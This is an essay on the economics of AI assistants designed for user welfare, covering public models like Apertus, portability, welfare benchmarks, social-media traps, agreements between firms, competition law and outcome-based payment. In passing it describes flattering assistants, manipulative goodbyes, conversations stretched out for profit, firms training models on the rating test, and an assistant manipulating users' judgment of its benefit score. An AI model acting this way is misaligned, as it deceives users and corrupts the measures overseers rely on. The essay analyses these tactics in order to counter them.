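Public broadcasters show what can happen when a service doesn't depend on sales. In 2025, a British household that watched live television paid £174.50 a year towards the BBC, however much of the BBC it watched, so the BBC earned nothing directly from an extra hour of viewing. In a 2013 study of six countries, Stuart Soroka and colleagues found that watching public television news generally increased people's knowledge of current affairs more than watching commercial news did. Some public broadcasters did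 much better than others, and the researchers linked the differences partly to independence and public funding.

Politicians can take away a public broadcaster's funding and its independence. In July 2025, the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed the money shut down. In Poland, the party that won the 2015 election turned public television into a mouthpiece for the government. A public broadcaster also can't ignore its ratings for long, because voters resent paying for programmes they don't watch.

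Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released a publicly funded language model called Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. People downloaded it more than four million times in its first year, and its team knew of at least 70 outside deployments, according to Sara Ibrahim's (2026) Swissinfo article *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate official documents, and its migration office benefits most because it handles confidential papers in many languages. But Liip, a Zurich digital agency that tested Apertus on citizens' questions, found its answers less faithful to their sources than those of commercial models and had not used it for any client. An engineer at a firm that uses Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind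 the best American models.

These customers chose Apertus for its openness, privacy and languages, so its record is weak evidence of demand for an assistant designed for user welfare. Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot built on Apertus, is closer to such an assistant. It doesn't present itself as a person or encourage long sessions, and it shows people how much time they have spent, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Current AI, the international partnership behind Alpha Chat, is seeking $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year, which is about 2.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025.

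Running a public assistant need not be expensive. A free ChatGPT user was estimated to cost $5 a year in computing. At that rate, serving all nine million people in Switzerland would cost $45 million a year. Swiss households already pay 335 francs a year each for public radio and television. Public AI, a non-profit, already offers the public free access to Apertus. It is harder to make a model good enough that people choose it over ChatGPT, and public researchers lack the billions of user reactions that commercial firms learn from. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports a small new source of feedback. Since September 2026, users of Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, have been able to volunteer feedback to the Apertus team. However, if the team trained Apertus to maximise users' approval, the model could become as flattering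 as a commercial one.

### Why ratings have to come before easy switching

Data portability lets people who change assistants take their conversations and other records with them. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided, though this right may not cover what an assistant has inferred about them. Interoperability goes further by letting people on one service interact with people on another. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, WhatsApp began exchanging messages with two small rivals in Europe in late 2025. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a similar requirement, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues note in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). Senators introduced the latest version, the ACCESS Act, in May 2025.

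Easier switching can hurt a firm that aims at user welfare if people can't recognise what is good for them. On the invented scale of flattery used earlier, an assistant's appeal peaks at 6 and its users' welfare at 3. Suppose every assistant is at 6 and one firm lowers its assistant to 5. Its users gain 5 points of welfare but lose 1 point of appeal, and they notice only the loss of appeal. They stay if switching takes 2 points of effort, but leave for a more flattering rival if portability reduces that effort to half a point.

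If a trusted rating instead leads people to count half of any gain in welfare, the candid assistant becomes 1.5 points more attractive than its rivals. Nobody moves to it if the burden of switching is 2 points, but everyone does if the burden is half a point. By reducing that burden, portability now helps the candid firm as much as it hurt it before.

Ratings of quality that buyers can't easily see can shift demand. The US government has published star ratings for nursing homes since 2008, and Rachel Werner and colleagues found in 2016 that one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share while five-star homes gained over 6%. But homes supplied some of the data themselves, and some homes inflated their figures. An AI company could similarly inflate its rating by training its model on the test used to rate it.

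### Benchmarks for agency and well-being

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible basis for such ratings. It measured whether 25 models ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. For each behaviour, one AI model generated 3,000 candidate requests, and the researchers kept 500. Another model graded each answer by deducting points from ten. For instance, an answer lost seven points if it gave the solution to a student who had asked only for guidance.

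Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. The benchmark also detected changes that a customer might miss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building models that refuse close relationships.

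A single overall score would hide disagreements about what is good for users. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user and 25.1% on avoiding value manipulation, while xAI's averaged 17.8% and 52%. Anthropic leads by 42% to 35% if the two behaviours count equally, but xAI leads by 41% to 37% if avoiding value manipulation counts twice as much. The manipulation test is also rather odd, since it involves users who care deeply about things like palindromes and would give up money for them.

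*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses a rubric that rewards answers for deepening a user's sense of purpose, and gives some credit for strongly persuading the user to act in line with a chosen aspect of flourishing. A model could lose points for the same behaviour in a test of agency. Publishing separate scores would let users choose between these standards, although many would probably look only at the first number.

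Both benchmarks grade answers but don't measure what happens to people afterwards. The AI grader in HumanAgencyBench agreed with the average human rater more closely than individual humans did, but human raters can also be wrong about which answers help. Sturgeon and colleagues call their benchmark a diagnostic tool and warn against using it as a leaderboard or a training target. A rating agency could use it to choose which models to test in randomised trials with real users. The three-week trial of sycophantic and neutral chatbots described earlier was short enough to produce results before developers replaced the models.

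### When users would leave together but not alone

A person can recognise that a product makes them worse off and still have a good reason to keep it if everyone they know uses it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap* and tested for it with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much students would need if the other participants at their university also received an offer to leave. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate their accounts.

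The table shows the average answers of people who used each platform. A minus sign means they would pay to be rid of it.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Leave when others may leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | −$24 | −$6 |

The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a random offer and carry it out if a student's answers implied that they would accept it. According to the 2023 working paper *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students knew the joint deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of their university signed up. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that threshold at about 45%.

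The difference in a user's welfare between quitting alone and everyone quitting together measures how unpleasant it is to be left out. The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it, but would be another $55 worse off if they alone quit. Being left out therefore costs them $79, and the figure for Instagram is $53. Among Instagram users who wished it didn't exist, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Maps apps don't seem to have this problem, since only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without them.

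The results are less clear for TikTok than the averages suggest. About 60% of its users put a negative value on it in the experiment, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. A month off TikTok alongside friends may appeal to people who wouldn't want to lose it for good. All the participants were students, who may care more than older adults do about what their friends are doing.

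The middle row also suggests that a pact to quit would be fragile. TikTok users wanted $39 to give it up even when they expected some others to leave, so each would be tempted to return. Parents have tried to solve a similar problem with the American "Wait Until 8th" pledge, in which families agree to delay buying smartphones for their children, but only once ten families in the same school year have signed. Some of the researchers behind the experiment have founded a company, Nomo, that organises group breaks from social media. They say it is an open question whether many people will use such schemes.

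### Whether AI assistants can create the same trap

The trap arises only if people who don't use a product become worse off as others adopt it. This is unlikely for most uses of an AI assistant, because someone whose friends all use ChatGPT can use Claude, or neither, and keep the same social life. Companion apps depend even less on a shared network. However, firms could create one. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, which makes staying away less attractive without improving the product. An AI company could do the same with group chats that only its own customers can join. OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in late 2025, and interoperability would prevent them from becoming a reason to stay with ChatGPT.

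Competition between users is a more likely source of the trap. If a teacher marks essays on a curve, a student who writes unaided may get a lower grade because classmates use AI. Each student might want payment to give up AI alone but be willing to pay for the whole class to give it up. An employee whose colleagues use AI to produce twice as many reports is in a similar position.

That pressure pushes people to use AI, but not any particular assistant. The student could choose one that explains the argument and leaves the writing to them, if it raised their grade as much as one that wrote the essay. If it didn't, the school could solve the problem by having everyone write their essays in the classroom. Asking the experiment's questions about AI assistants at a university would show how common these traps are.

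### Agreements between firms

AI companies could also agree with one another to give up harmful tactics. Suppose two companion apps could each drop manipulative goodbyes. The table shows one app's profit, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival drops them | Rival keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| App drops them | 10 | 5 |
| App keeps them | 12 | 8 |

Each app would earn 10 if both dropped the tactic and 8 if both kept it. But each earns more by keeping it whatever the other does, so a promise to drop it is unlikely to hold unless something enforces it.

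Monitoring makes the promise more credible. If one company is caught cheating, its rival goes back to the tactic too. Compared with honouring the agreement, the cheat gains 2 a month until it is caught and loses 2 a month afterwards. If both companies expect the market to last two years, cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for more than one year. An outsider can easily check for manipulative goodbyes by saying goodbye to the app a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. It is much harder to check whether a rival has given more weight to user ratings in training.

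Penalties can replace or strengthen this threat. If an auditor has a 25% chance of catching a cheat in a given month, a fine above 8 makes cheating unprofitable when the rival complies. A fine above 12 makes complying the better choice even when the rival cheats.

Firms are unlikely to agree to drop a tactic that makes money from their own customers rather than by taking customers from rivals. If both apps earned 11 by keeping manipulative goodbyes, neither would want the agreement, even if it were well enforced. Tactics are more likely to make money this way in apps that sell ads than in apps that charge a flat fee. Firms outside the agreement can also undermine it, and anyone can build a companion app on a model with downloadable weights.

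### What competition law allows

Competition law limits these agreements because firms that agree to compete less on one feature often harm their customers. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself but usually weigh the benefits and harms of shared product standards. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but defendants can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public. AI companies could still defend a narrow standard on how assistants handle goodbyes as a way to give customers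 reliable information or a better product. An agreement on prices, or on how much to spend on making their assistants attractive, would be much harder to defend. American antitrust law also generally allows companies to lobby together for a law that binds them all.

EU law is more open to such agreements. An agreement that restricts competition is legal if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions it needs and leaves enough competition. In 1999, the Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers with over 90% of the European market agree to stop selling their least efficient machines. Buyers saved on electricity, and everyone benefited from less pollution.

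The exception can fail when customers don't value the benefit enough. In 2015, the Dutch competition authority objected to an agreement among supermarkets to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. It estimated that the change would cost consumers €1.46 per kilo, while they were willing to pay only €0.82. An agreement to make assistants less flattering could fail the same test, because users who don't notice the harm of flattery won't pay to avoid it. Its supporters would need evidence from trials that flattery harms users, as well as surveys of what people want.

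### Paying for users' outcomes

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that intermediaries negotiate with AI companies on behalf of thousands of users and pay according to how much the assistant improves those users' lives, as judged by the users' own values. A large group might be able to demand special terms that a single customer paying $20 a month can't.

Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* describes an intermediary that interviews users about what they want and whether they got it, groups those with similar needs, and agrees a minimum and maximum price with each supplier. Airlines already pay some engine makers for hours flown instead of repairs, and some health insurers pay for patients' health outcomes. The institute says such contracts work when benefits are measurable, checking is cheap and neither side knows much more than the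 other. It expects AI to make all three conditions more common.

Suppose an AI company gets between $10 and $30 a month per user, depending on a benefit score from 0 to 1. At a score of 0.6 it gets $22. If it prolongs conversations by 300 messages that cost 2 cents each, it spends another $6. If the wasted time also lowers the score to 0.4, its payment falls to $18, so it ends up $10 worse off. A change that costs $1 and raises the score by 0.1 raises its payment by $2.

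The score would have to be hard to manipulate. The institute worries about garages bribing customers for good reviews. An assistant is unusually well placed to manipulate its score because it talks to its users every day and can influence how they think their lives are going. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to repair their relationships. An intermediary could also ask friends or check school results, though this would involve some loss of privacy.

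It would also be hard to measure how much the assistant contributed to a person's well-being. Giving up AI for two weeks changed loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations. An intermediary would need to randomly assign about 1,600 people to each of two assistants to reliably detect a difference that small between them. The institute planned to start with a trial of 200 people, in which the intermediary would pay organisers of social events instead of AI companies. With 100 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

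Even a reliable intermediary would need customers, and people who don't notice that their assistant is bad for them have little reason to join. Health insurers and employers may be easier to recruit because they already buy services for large groups, but employers would probably pay for productivity rather than user welfare.
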